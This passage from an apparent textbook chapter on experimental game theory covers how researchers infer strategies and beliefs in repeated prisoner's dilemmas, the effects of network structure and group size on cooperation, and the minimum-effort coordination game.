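Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 paper introduced the strategy frequency estimation method, the usual way to weigh such possibilities. The researcher lists candidate strategies, in this case the three in the table, and assumes that each player follows one of them throughout but sometimes makes a mistake. She also assumes that every choice has the same probability, β, of matching the player's strategy. If β is 1, nobody makes mistakes, and if it is 1/2, choices are random.

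In the formal version that Fréchette and Yuksel give, the likelihood of a person's choices under a strategy is β multiplied by itself once for every match, times 1 − β for every mismatch. If β is 0.9, the likelihoods for Cara are

always cooperate (4 matches, 1 mismatch): 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066

tit-for-tat (5 matches): 0.9⁵ = 0.590

grim trigger (3 matches, 2 mismatches): 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007.

The researcher does not know how common each strategy is, so she tries possible shares. If 20% of people always cooperate, 50% play tit-for-tat and 30% play grim trigger, the probability of Cara's choices is 0.2 × 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.31. She calculates this probability for every player and multiplies the results. A computer searches for the shares and the β that make the product as large as possible.

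Ben's ten cooperative choices have a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under all three strategies. His data therefore do not affect the estimated shares, which depend on the players who experienced a defection.

The method estimates the share of a population that uses each strategy, and it is less reliable for classifying individuals. With the shares above, the probability that Cara plays tit-for-tat is 95%. For Ben it is 50%, the same as for a randomly chosen person. A researcher who assigns each person their most likely strategy would label Ben a tit-for-tat player and have an even chance of being wrong. In one experiment discussed below, the estimated share of tit-for-tat was 36%, but this approach assigned it to 59% of individuals.

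### What the estimates depend on

The researcher can find only the strategies on her list. Using data from one treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55% of players used tit-for-tat. Yves Breitmoser, using a different list, estimated that 90% used a strategy called semi-grim. Semi-grim players nearly always cooperate after mutual cooperation, rarely cooperate after mutual defection, and choose at random if only one player defected.

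A strategy missing from the list may also go unnoticed if it resembles one that is there. For example, a player might follow tit-for-tat but defect after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Over ten rounds with a cooperative partner, nine of her choices would match tit-for-tat. With β = 0.9, the researcher expects one mismatch in ten from an ordinary tit-for-tat player, and would probably treat the deliberate defection as a mistake.

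The method also assumes that people don't change strategy between supergames. Someone who always defects in the first ten supergames and plays tit-for-tat in the next ten fits neither strategy well if the researcher pools all twenty. Researchers therefore usually estimate strategies from late supergames, after behaviour has settled, so the estimates give little information about how inexperienced people play or which strategies they try and abandon.

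### Letting players choose a whole strategy

Researchers can avoid these inferences by having players choose a strategy before the supergame starts and letting a computer carry it out. In a 2019 study, Dal Bó and Fréchette had participants design a strategy that responded to the previous round. In another treatment, participants picked from a list that included more complex strategies. Choosing strategies did not change how much people cooperated. The common strategies were tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection, as in estimates from ordinary play.

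A list of strategies might suggest some that participants would not have thought of. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2017, an early version of a 2018 article), Romero and Rosokha therefore had participants build strategies from if-then rules, such as "if we both defected in the last round, defect". Rules could cover any number of past rounds, and if several applied, the longest one determined the move. Tit-for-tat took four rules, including one for the first round and a default.

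Participants first played normally, then built rules that they could override, and finally had the rules play for them with no changes allowed. The game used the standard matrix, with a payoff of 32 for mutual cooperation. The continuation probability was 0.95, so supergames lasted 20 rounds on average. Each session had 60 supergames, which would have taken far too long to play by hand.

Building rules did not significantly change how much people cooperated. Most strategies behaved much like tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection, but many contained a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, as with the tit-for-tat player who defects after nine rounds. Students who tried to guess the last round against a grim trigger computer behaved similarly. These defection rules rarely came into play, but Romero and Rosokha think they explain why cooperation fell from the beginning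 to the end of supergames. In their simulations, the defection rules lowered cooperation but did not necessarily change the estimated strategies.

The two approaches therefore agree about the most common strategies, but estimation can miss details that affect how long cooperation lasts. Choosing a strategy in advance also has problems. As in one-shot games, people may plan a response that they would not actually make. Their choice is also binding, so a player who has chosen grim trigger must keep punishing even when she would rather forgive, which makes her threat more credible than in ordinary play.

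### Recovering beliefs about strategies

Neither approach shows why people choose their strategies. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected. Their 302 students played either eight-round supergames or randomly ended ones with δ = 7/8, which also last eight rounds on average. Both used the payoffs from Embrey and colleagues' easy version. From the fifth supergame on, the students stated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, after making their own choice but before seeing the partner's. Accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. Asking for these beliefs had no significant effect on how often the students cooperated in the first round.

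After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, students put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 8 at less than 60% if that was the last round, and at more than 95% if the game might continue. They were still too optimistic in the game with a known end. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, they overestimated cooperation in round 7 by 13 percentage points. This optimism makes it seem safe to keep cooperating for longer than is best, which helps explain why cooperation unravels slowly.

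Round-by-round answers can also show what strategies a player expects. In an example from Aoyagi and colleagues, a player thinks that her partner always defects, always cooperates or plays grim trigger. Before the game, she puts the chance that he cooperates in round 1 at 60%, so she must think there is a 40% chance that he always defects. In round 1 she defects and he cooperates, which rules out that he always defects. In round 2, he will cooperate if he always cooperates and defect if he plays grim trigger. If she now puts the chance that he cooperates at 10%, her original 60% must have consisted of 6% for always cooperating and 54% for grim trigger.

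One player rarely sees enough different histories for this to work. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore estimated each student's strategy from their choices, grouped students with the same strategy and estimated shared beliefs for each group. The table shows four groups from late supergames in the game with a random ending.

| Student's own strategy | Share given this label | What they thought partners played | How well their strategy paid, given that belief |
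|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 59% | 28% grim trigger, 25% tit-for-tat, 47% others | Close to the best |
| Always defect | 10% | 100% always defect | Close to the best |
| Grim trigger | 9% | 80% grim trigger, 13% tit-for-tat, 7% others | Close to the best |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 80% always cooperate, 20% tit-for-tat | The worst |

Students with different strategies had very different beliefs, and most strategies made sense given those beliefs. People who always defected expected everyone else to do the same. Selfishness is enough to explain their choice, but they might have cooperated with a partner they trusted. Unconditional cooperators thought they could exploit most partners but did not, which suggests concern for the other player. However, only about seven people were in this group, so the estimates of their beliefs are uncertain.

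The 12% who always defected in the eight-round game are harder to explain. They thought that three quarters of partners would cooperate until round 7, yet they chose nearly the least profitable strategy against such partners, so neither pessimism nor a simple wish for money can explain their choice.

Practice did little to bring beliefs together in the game with a random ending. Most pairs cooperated, so few students saw how a partner would react to a defection, which is the same difficulty a researcher has with Anna and Ben. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports another experiment, in which people tried to infer strategies from records of play. When a record fitted several strategies, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. A player who makes the same inference has a reason not to defect, so she may never find out whether her partner would have punished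 her.

### The same defection from different beliefs

David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha collected both strategies and beliefs directly. Their 394 students at Purdue University played 25 supergames with δ = 3/4 and the standard matrix, where mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48. Before each supergame, they chose one of ten strategies: the eight most common in estimates from earlier experiments, one that chose at random, and one that defected in the first round and then played grim trigger. Students first practised by playing against themselves and by testing pairs of strategies against each other.

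In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024), students also estimated the percentage of participants who had chosen each strategy in supergames 1 and 25, and earned more for accurate estimates. In the first supergame, this question came as a surprise after they had chosen their own strategy, so it could not influence that choice. Beliefs strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience. Most students chose strategies that paid well given their beliefs.

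*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, October 2026) reanalyses the same data and compares students who chose to always defect when mutual cooperation paid 32. One thought that everybody else would always defect. Another expected half of the others to always defect and half to answer each defection with two of their own. A student who thought all ten strategies equally likely would also have done best by always defecting. A researcher who saw only their choices could not tell these students apart.

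The analysis uses a theory called level-k reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that others choose at random and picks the best reply to that. A level-2 player assumes that others are level-1 players and picks the best reply to them. Gill and Rosokha classified students by whether their choices and beliefs were close enough to these patterns:

| Consistent with | Supergame 1 | Supergame 25 |
|---|---|---|
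| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Both | 35% | 26% |
| Neither | 31% | 34% |

The shift from level 1 to level 2 suggests that some students learned to think about how others reason. But even with both kinds of data, about 60% of students fitted both levels or neither. Level-1 beliefs are also hard to interpret. In the first supergame, the largest group of students with similar beliefs typically assigned exactly 10% probability to each of the ten strategies. A level-1 player should give this answer, but it is also the easiest answer for someone who has no idea.

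Choosing from a list also seems to have affected learning. When mutual cooperation paid well, cooperation stayed roughly constant over the 25 supergames, whereas under direct response it usually grows with practice.

### Choosing separately for the last round

Beliefs help explain why a selfish player cooperates, but a player who would cooperate even without future reward may hold the same beliefs. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated these motives in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*. Pairs at Tilburg University played a sequential prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.6. In every round, players made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Second movers made four choices, because they also chose separately for a cooperative and an uncooperative first move. The computer then revealed whether the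 round was the last and carried out the choices that applied.

A second mover who returns cooperation only when the game continues is protecting her future earnings, since pessimism can't explain a defection in reply to cooperation. Second movers' plans were divided as follows:

| Plan | If the game continues | If the round is the last | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
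| Reputation building | Return cooperation | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Return cooperation | Return cooperation | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation building produced 57% of second movers' cooperative actions. If players had been unable to plan a different choice for the last round, 31% of plans would have looked like conditional cooperation, and most of that cooperation would have come from reputation builders. A researcher who treats conditional cooperation in a repeated game as a preference for fairness could therefore greatly overestimate that preference.

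First movers responded to reputation building, cooperating in 79% of continuing rounds after a cooperative reply and 28% after a defection. But reputation building earned second movers an average of 48.0 points, about the same as the 48.1 from always defecting.

The method cannot sort first movers in the same way. In 42% of their plans, they cooperated only if the game continued. Some may have cared only about money, but others may have been willing to cooperate in the last round and defected because they rightly expected most second movers to defect.

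The unusual format does not seem to have changed behaviour. Mutual cooperation was between 16% and 19% in the main treatment and in two control treatments, one of which used direct response throughout. But with 30 pairs in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The small sample also makes the percentages for the plans imprecise, since 6% of 30 second movers is about two people.

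The payoffs probably made the strategic share look larger than it would be in many other games. In the last round, a second mover had to give up 11 points to give a cooperative partner 12. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, she would return cooperation here only if her β (how much she minds being ahead) was above 0.48, compared with 0.26 in the standard matrix. But each pair played only one supergame, lasting 2.7 rounds on average. Reuben and Suetens note that people may learn to cooperate strategically with practice, so a longer experiment could have found more strategic cooperation.

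Researchers can also compare how the same people behave in two games. Anna Dreber and colleagues found no correlation between using cooperative strategies in randomly ended repeated games and giving in a one-shot dictator game. This fits with the idea that future rewards, not generosity, drive cooperation in repeated games. It is weaker evidence than the last-round choices, because someone who would return a partner's cooperation may see no reason to give money to a person who has done nothing for her.

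## Cooperation in all-to-all groups and on fixed networks

Whether a player with several partners can punish a defector without hurting the others depends on how the researcher connects the players.

### What a network design specifies

A researcher who puts people on a network has to settle five things:

- whose payoffs each player's choice affects
- what each player sees, such as neighbours' choices, neighbours' earnings or the choices of people further away
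- how many neighbours each player has (the degree, k)
- whether a player makes one choice for all neighbours or a separate choice for each
- whether neighbours stay the same from round to round.

Suppose Anna has four neighbours, and Ben defects while the other three cooperate. The table shows what happens if she wants to defect against Ben in the next round.

| | Same neighbours every round | New neighbours every round |
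|---|---|---|
| One choice for all | She also has to defect against the three who cooperated | She defects against people who may have done nothing to her |
| A separate choice for each | She can defect against Ben alone | She can no longer reach Ben |

A player can reciprocate with a particular neighbour only if she chooses separately for each neighbour and keeps the same neighbours over time. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (2016) notes that theories of cooperation on networks usually assume one choice for all neighbours. Most experiments use the same design, which makes the game more like a public goods game than a set of prisoner's dilemmas. David Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, let players choose separately for each neighbour.

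What players see also limits how they can behave. For example, a player who does not know her neighbours' earnings cannot copy the neighbour who earned the most.

### Control conditions and the number of partners

If 24 people on a ring cooperate more than 24 people in an all-to-all group, the ring structure may have helped. But each person on the ring has two partners, one on either side, while each person in the all-to-all group has 23, and the number of partners alone could explain the difference.

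*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) measured how much group size matters, using all-to-all groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic game, a cooperator earned 6 points if nobody else cooperated and 14 if everybody else did, while a defector earned 10 and 18 in the same two cases. In between, earnings rose in proportion to the share of the others who cooperated. At every group size, cooperating therefore reduced a player's own earnings by 4 points and raised the others' combined earnings by 8. The equilibrium threshold for δ was also 0.5 at every size.

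Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, but the game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Each participant played 21 supergames in groups of varying size, with the basic payoffs or with one of two sets less favourable to cooperation. People cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. With experience, cooperation rose in pairs and groups of three but not in larger groups.

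Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty. Suppose one defection makes everyone defect for good, and Anna thinks each of the others will start by cooperating with probability p. She benefits from cooperating only if all N − 1 others cooperate too, which has probability p^(N − 1). The software updated play every tenth of a second, so after the first step she can expect 599 more. By cooperating, she gives up 4 points in the first step and gains 4 in each later step if everyone cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile if 599 × p^(N − 1) ≥ 1.

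| Players | Chance that all others cooperate, if each is 80% likely to | Confidence Anna needs in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 64% | 4% |
| 4 | 51% | 12% |
| 6 | 33% | 28% |
| 9 | 17% | 45% |

People can't react within a tenth of a second, so they need more confidence than this, but the confidence they need still rises with group size.

Strategic uncertainty may not be the whole explanation. The equilibrium threshold is the same at every group size only if a single defection makes everyone defect. One defector lowers a cooperator's earnings from 14 points to 6 in a pair, but only to 13 in a group of nine. Players also saw how many people were cooperating but not who had defected. If cooperators in a large group tolerate one defector, defecting is profitable even when everybody expects the others to cooperate.

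A researcher can hold the number of partners constant by keeping the network but reshuffling people's positions every round, which removes only the persistence of ties. Persistent ties affect cooperation in two ways. They let neighbours reciprocate, as in any repeated game, and they let cooperators end up next to other cooperators. Either could explain higher cooperation on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one.

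A researcher who wants to study only the pattern of links can compare fixed networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. For example, people with five neighbours each could form separate groups of six, where all of a person's neighbours are linked to each other, or one large network where few of a person's neighbours are linked.

| Control for a fixed network | Number of partners | Same partners every round? | What could explain a difference |
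|---|---|---|---|
| One all-to-all group | Larger | Yes | Number of partners or pattern of links |
| Reshuffled positions | Same | No | Repayment or clustering of cooperators |
| Separate groups of k + 1 | Same | Yes | Pattern of links |

### When cooperation can spread on a network

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues derived a simple condition for cooperation to spread on a fixed network. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. Cooperation can spread if

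b/c > k.

The rule assumes that players neither think ahead nor respond to how others treat them. Each player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. From time to time a player copies one of her neighbours, and she is more likely to copy those who earn more.

Suppose everyone has four neighbours and cooperating costs 10 per neighbour, or 40 per round. The table shows a player's earnings when cooperating gives each neighbour 30 or 50.

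| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator, b = 30 | Defector, b = 30 | Cooperator, b = 50 | Defector, b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |

A defector earns 40 more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. But copying creates clusters, so cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. In the model, when a player chooses whom to copy, the cooperators around her have on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defectors around her. That extra neighbour is worth b, so cooperators earn more if b is greater than 40. With b = 50, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 60 and a defector with one earns 50. With b = 30, they earn 20 and 30, so the defector is more likely to be copied.

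Many prisoner's dilemmas do not have a single cost and benefit. For these, theorists replace b/c with

(R + T − P − S) / (P + T − R − S),

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating against a defector. For the standard matrix this ratio is 53/23, or about 2.3. The rule therefore predicts that cooperation can spread if everyone has two neighbours but not if everyone has four.

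The threshold also depends on how often players update their strategies. In the models of *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024), cooperation can spread even when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is below the average degree, if players with many neighbours update less often than those with few.

### Large lattices and uneven networks

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square lattice who always copied the highest earner around them, and found that cooperation could thrive. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) repeated the set-up with people in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placing 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice whose edges were joined so that everyone had eight neighbours. Each round, players made one choice that applied to all eight neighbours, then saw each neighbour's choice and earnings. From each neighbour,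 a player earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents by defecting against a cooperator and nothing if the neighbour defected.

The students played 47 rounds in fixed positions, then 60 with positions reshuffled every round, then 58 in new fixed positions. They did not know when each part would end. Cooperation started above 50% and settled at a low level after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% throughout the reshuffled part. When positions became fixed again, it started at 32% and soon fell back to about the same level.

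Everyone played the reshuffled part after seeing cooperation fail on the fixed lattice, so the low cooperation at its start could come from that experience. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* by analysing an experiment in which separate groups played each version. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the 15 groups on fixed lattices and the 10 reshuffled groups, which had 400 players in total.

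Other simulations had suggested that cooperation would do especially well on networks where a few people have many neighbours and most have few. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. On a 25 × 25 lattice, 625 students played with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a scale-free network, where the number of neighbours varies widely, here from 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in Madrid.

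Over 51 rounds in fixed positions, cooperation fell from around 60% to around 30% on both networks, along nearly identical paths. In the following 59 rounds, with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation started at about the level where the fixed part had ended. In the scale-free network, cooperation rates did not clearly differ between people with many neighbours and people with few, but there were too few highly connected people for a precise comparison.

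### The same degree in different shapes

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, gave every player five neighbours and varied only the pattern of links. In each experiment, 24 people recruited online played a public goods game for ten rounds, and each person's contributions benefited that person and their neighbours. The patterns ranged from four separate all-to-all groups of six to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely neighbours of each other. Players saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings.

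Across 23 experiments, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference between networks in any round. Networks that started with higher contributions tended to stay higher, but the pattern of links can't explain first-round differences, because every player saw five neighbours on every network. Suri and Watts think the same problem affects an earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar, which reported differences between network shapes. Most of those differences were already present in the first 20 of the 80 rounds.

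To find out why the network's shape didn't matter, Suri and Watts put computer players in four of the 24 positions without telling the others. People contributed more when the computer players next to them always contributed everything, and less when those players contributed nothing, so participants were conditional cooperators. When two neighbours of the same computer player were also linked to each other, their contributions became more alike. This could happen through both rising or both falling, so clustering didn't raise contributions on average.

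The computers also had little influence beyond their immediate neighbours. In another set of experiments, Suri and Watts placed four fully cooperative computers in two adjacent pairs. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had without computers. People next to two of the computers contributed less than people who had been next to one, which suggests that very generous neighbours tempted some players to free ride. Jordan, Rand and colleagues found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) that both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread between neighbours on relatively fixed networks. If both spread, the pattern of links can speed up changes in behaviour without favouring cooperation.

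### Rings with few neighbours and large benefits

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs did not satisfy b/c > k. They placed people on rings, with half of each person's neighbours on each side. Cooperators paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received the same benefit. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

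In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit of 60 points. Players kept fixed positions in some sessions and were reshuffled in others. Cooperation stayed high and stable on the fixed rings but declined on the reshuffled ones, and the gap in the second half of the game was statistically significant (p = 0.039).

In the second experiment, 1,163 online participants played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Rand and colleagues combined benefits of 20, 40 and 60 points with two, four and six neighbours. Three of the nine combinations satisfied the rule (b/c > k), namely benefits of 40 and 60 with two neighbours, and 60 with four. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in those three and kept falling in the other six. Final-round cooperation was also significantly higher when b/c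 exceeded k than when it equalled k. The rule still helped to predict the outcome after adjustment for b/c itself, so the larger benefits alone did not explain the result.

Cooperators also formed clusters in the three successful combinations. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the other six combinations, but not in these three. When Rand and colleagues reshuffled the positions every round, the clusters disappeared and cooperation declined even though b/c was above k.

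### Do people copy high earners?

Rand and colleagues' explanation would reconcile their results with most of the earlier failures. That leaves open whether it also explains the exceptions and whether people copy high earners.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested both in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, where 144 participants in Brussels, mostly students, played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices with four neighbours each. The payoffs were equivalent to a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the same ratio as in the example with b = 50. From Rand and colleagues' results, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45–60% of choices to be cooperative. Cooperation started at 50% but fell to about 30% within ten rounds, then stayed between 30% and 40%.

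The table compares the experiments by their ratio of benefit to cost.

| Experiment | b/c | Neighbours | Is b/c above k? | Cooperation on the fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 5.67 | 8 | No | Above 50%, then about 20% |
| Rand and colleagues, six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Levelled off |
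| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | About 60%, then about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, scale-free | 5.67 | 3.1 on average | Yes | About 60%, then about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Yes | 50%, then 30–40% |

Rand and colleagues already knew about the two networks in Spanish schools. They replied that two networks give only two independent observations, and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Experimenting can break up a cluster of cooperators, because a person surrounded by cooperators may defect just to see what happens. In Rand and colleagues' successful combinations, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, theory requires b/c to be above 4.99 when players have four neighbours, so the ratio of 5 in Brussels was only just high enough.

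The size of the Brussels lattices is another problem for the test. The simple rule holds for networks much larger than the number of neighbours. In 2007 Peter Taylor, Troy Day and Geoff Wild derived a version for N players:

b/c > (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

For 16 people with four neighbours each, b/c must be above 7, so the copying model doesn't predict that cooperation will spread on these lattices. For 24 people with four neighbours, roughly the size of Rand and colleagues' online rings, the threshold is 5.5, and b/c in their experiment was 6. For the lattice of 625 students, the threshold was about 4.04 and b/c was 5.67. The decline in cooperation on that lattice is therefore better evidence against the rule than the decline in Brussels, unless the students experimented much more than Rand and colleagues' participants did.

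The evidence against copying comes mostly from individual choices. In Madrid, more than 70% of choices matched what the highest earner in the neighbourhood had done, but Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches when they randomly moved players to other positions in the data, keeping each player's series of choices intact. With only two options, many choices will match by accident. In a questionnaire afterwards, no player reported copying the highest-earning neighbour.

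Players were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, but only if they had just cooperated themselves. In the last part of the Madrid experiment, a cooperator was more than 50% likely to cooperate again if at least three of her eight neighbours had cooperated. A player who had just defected was unlikely to cooperate, and was slightly less likely to when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. The Spanish school students behaved similarly on both networks, and differences between their neighbours' earnings did not predict their next choice.

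People who respond this way may not benefit from clusters. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster sees defectors next to her and becomes more likely to defect, even if the people inside the cluster earn more than the defectors outside it.

Grujić and Lenaerts found some signs of copying. They showed neighbours' earnings to 80 participants and hid them from the other 64. When earnings differed a lot, people who could see them were more likely to change their behaviour. But defectors earned more on average, so copying high earners would have spread defection. Visible earnings slightly reduced cooperation in one analysis, although the overall distributions of cooperation did not differ significantly. An emotional reaction to earning less than a neighbour could also have produced this effect.

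Even if people seldom copy high earners, b/c > k could predict behaviour, as it did in Rand and colleagues' experiment, because the condition also matters to players who never copy anyone. If cooperating costs Anna 40 points and each cooperating neighbour gives her 50, she gains 10 points when one neighbour cooperates. If each gives her only 30, she needs two cooperating neighbours to come out ahead. A selfish player who hopes to keep a neighbour cooperating therefore has more reason to cooperate when b/c is above k. So does a conditional cooperator who is willing to help as long as she doesn't lose money, a possibility that Rand and colleagues mention.

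They also argue that repetition alone can't explain their result, because people in the earlier experiments kept the same neighbours too and still stopped cooperating. This doesn't rule out repayment, since those experiments mostly had lower benefits or more neighbours, which weaken the incentive to repay. The reshuffled rings don't rule it out either, because reshuffling prevents repayment as well as clustering. Hiding neighbours' earnings on the successful rings would be a better test, because if cooperation stayed high, players could not be sustaining it by copying whoever earned the most.

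In experiments so far, large benefits and few neighbours can keep cooperation stable on a fixed network, but the theoretical threshold b/c > k is not reliable for people. Conditional cooperation fits their individual choices better than copying does.

### Playing several games at once

Separate choices let a player reciprocate with each neighbour individually, but they also mean that she plays several games at once. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, tested whether this alone affects cooperation, with 316 students in the UK. In one game, a player could pay 2 points to give a partner 4, and in the other, 2 points gave the partner 3. Some students played only one of the games. Others played both at once, either with the same partner or with two different partners. The version with different partners is in effect a ring of four people who choose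 separately for each neighbour. Everyone played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of taking place.

| | One game | Both games, same partner | Both games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when 2 points gave 4 | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Cooperation when 2 points gave 3 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Playing two games lowered cooperation by 16 to 18 percentage points, whoever the partners were, though one of the four differences fell just short of statistical significance. The gap appeared in the first round, before anyone could react to a defection, so retaliation spreading from one game to the other can't fully explain it.

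Students linked the two games when they played both with the same partner. In the game with the larger benefit, they cooperated about 90% of the time after a partner had cooperated in both games, and 65% after a partner had cooperated only in that game. With different partners, the figures were 86% and 84%. People with two neighbours could therefore respond to each neighbour almost entirely according to that neighbour's own behaviour, but they still cooperated less than people who played only one game.

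People on a network who make a separate choice for each neighbour play several games at once. If they cooperate less than pairs playing one game, the number of games may be the reason. A fairer comparison keeps the number of simultaneous games constant, for example by reshuffling people's neighbours without changing how many each person has.

### Groups that pairs cannot represent

A network of pairs also restricts which games a researcher can study. In their review *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour*, Battiston, Capraro and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks overlook interactions among several people at once, including some that affect cooperation. They recommend higher-order networks, which are mathematical descriptions that treat a group as a unit of its own.

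Some group games can be treated as a set of two-player games. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's groups, a player's earnings are the average of what she would earn by making the same choice in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. In an experiment by Marta Boczoń and colleagues, with groups of up to ten, a cooperator benefits only if every other member cooperates too.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara are in a group, and Cara defects. If they play in pairs, Anna still benefits from Ben's cooperation. If they share a project that needs all three to cooperate, Ben's cooperation doesn't benefit her. The network is the same in both cases, with all three linked to each other, so the researcher has to specify the group's payoffs as well as the links.

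## Coordination in groups and on networks

In a coordination game, people have to settle on one of several equilibria together, usually without having to choose between helping themselves and helping others. Researchers therefore ask which equilibrium a group reaches and how quickly. Announcing who moves first can help, as it did in the battle of the sexes, but the experiments below don't announce an order.

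Studies of coordination measure three different outcomes: agreement between neighbours, agreement across the whole group, and how good the agreed outcome is. Suppose 24 people on a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, try to give a face the same name. If twelve people in a row say Emily and the other twelve say Maddie, 42 of the 48 links (88%) join people who agree, but the group is split in half. A group can also agree completely on a poor outcome, as when everyone in a stag hunt chooses hare.

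### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game that resembles a production line, where the slowest worker sets the pace. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort.

| Your effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
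|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing alone. A player who goes up one step pays 10 cents and gains nothing, and a player who goes down one step saves 10 cents but loses 20. All seven numbers are therefore equilibria, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7.

Suppose the others will each choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, a player needs to be 50% sure that her partner will choose 7, while in a group of 15 she needs to be 95% sure that each of the other 14 will.

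In groups of 14 to 16, about a third of the students chose 7 in the first round and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. Van Huyck and colleagues then had some of the students play in pairs. Most pairs that stayed together soon reached 7, even though these students had already seen their large groups fail. Students who changed partners every round did less well and showed no steady movement towards either 7 or 1.

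Fixed and random pairs face the same risk in a single round, so the difference in their results comes from keeping the same partner. A player who chooses 7 when the partner chooses 1 earns 60 cents less than by choosing 1, but a fixed partner may respond by raising his effort. In random pairs, someone else would benefit from that increase. Comparing random pairs with large groups isolates the effect of group size better, because a player cannot teach a particular person to raise his effort in either setting.

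Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, notes that the traditional rules for choosing among equilibria do not explain these differences, and that strategic uncertainty seems to determine which equilibrium players reach. Feedback may also have mattered, because the large groups learned only the lowest choice in each round. A player who saw a 1 could not tell whether one person or everybody had chosen it.

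### Stag hunts on networks

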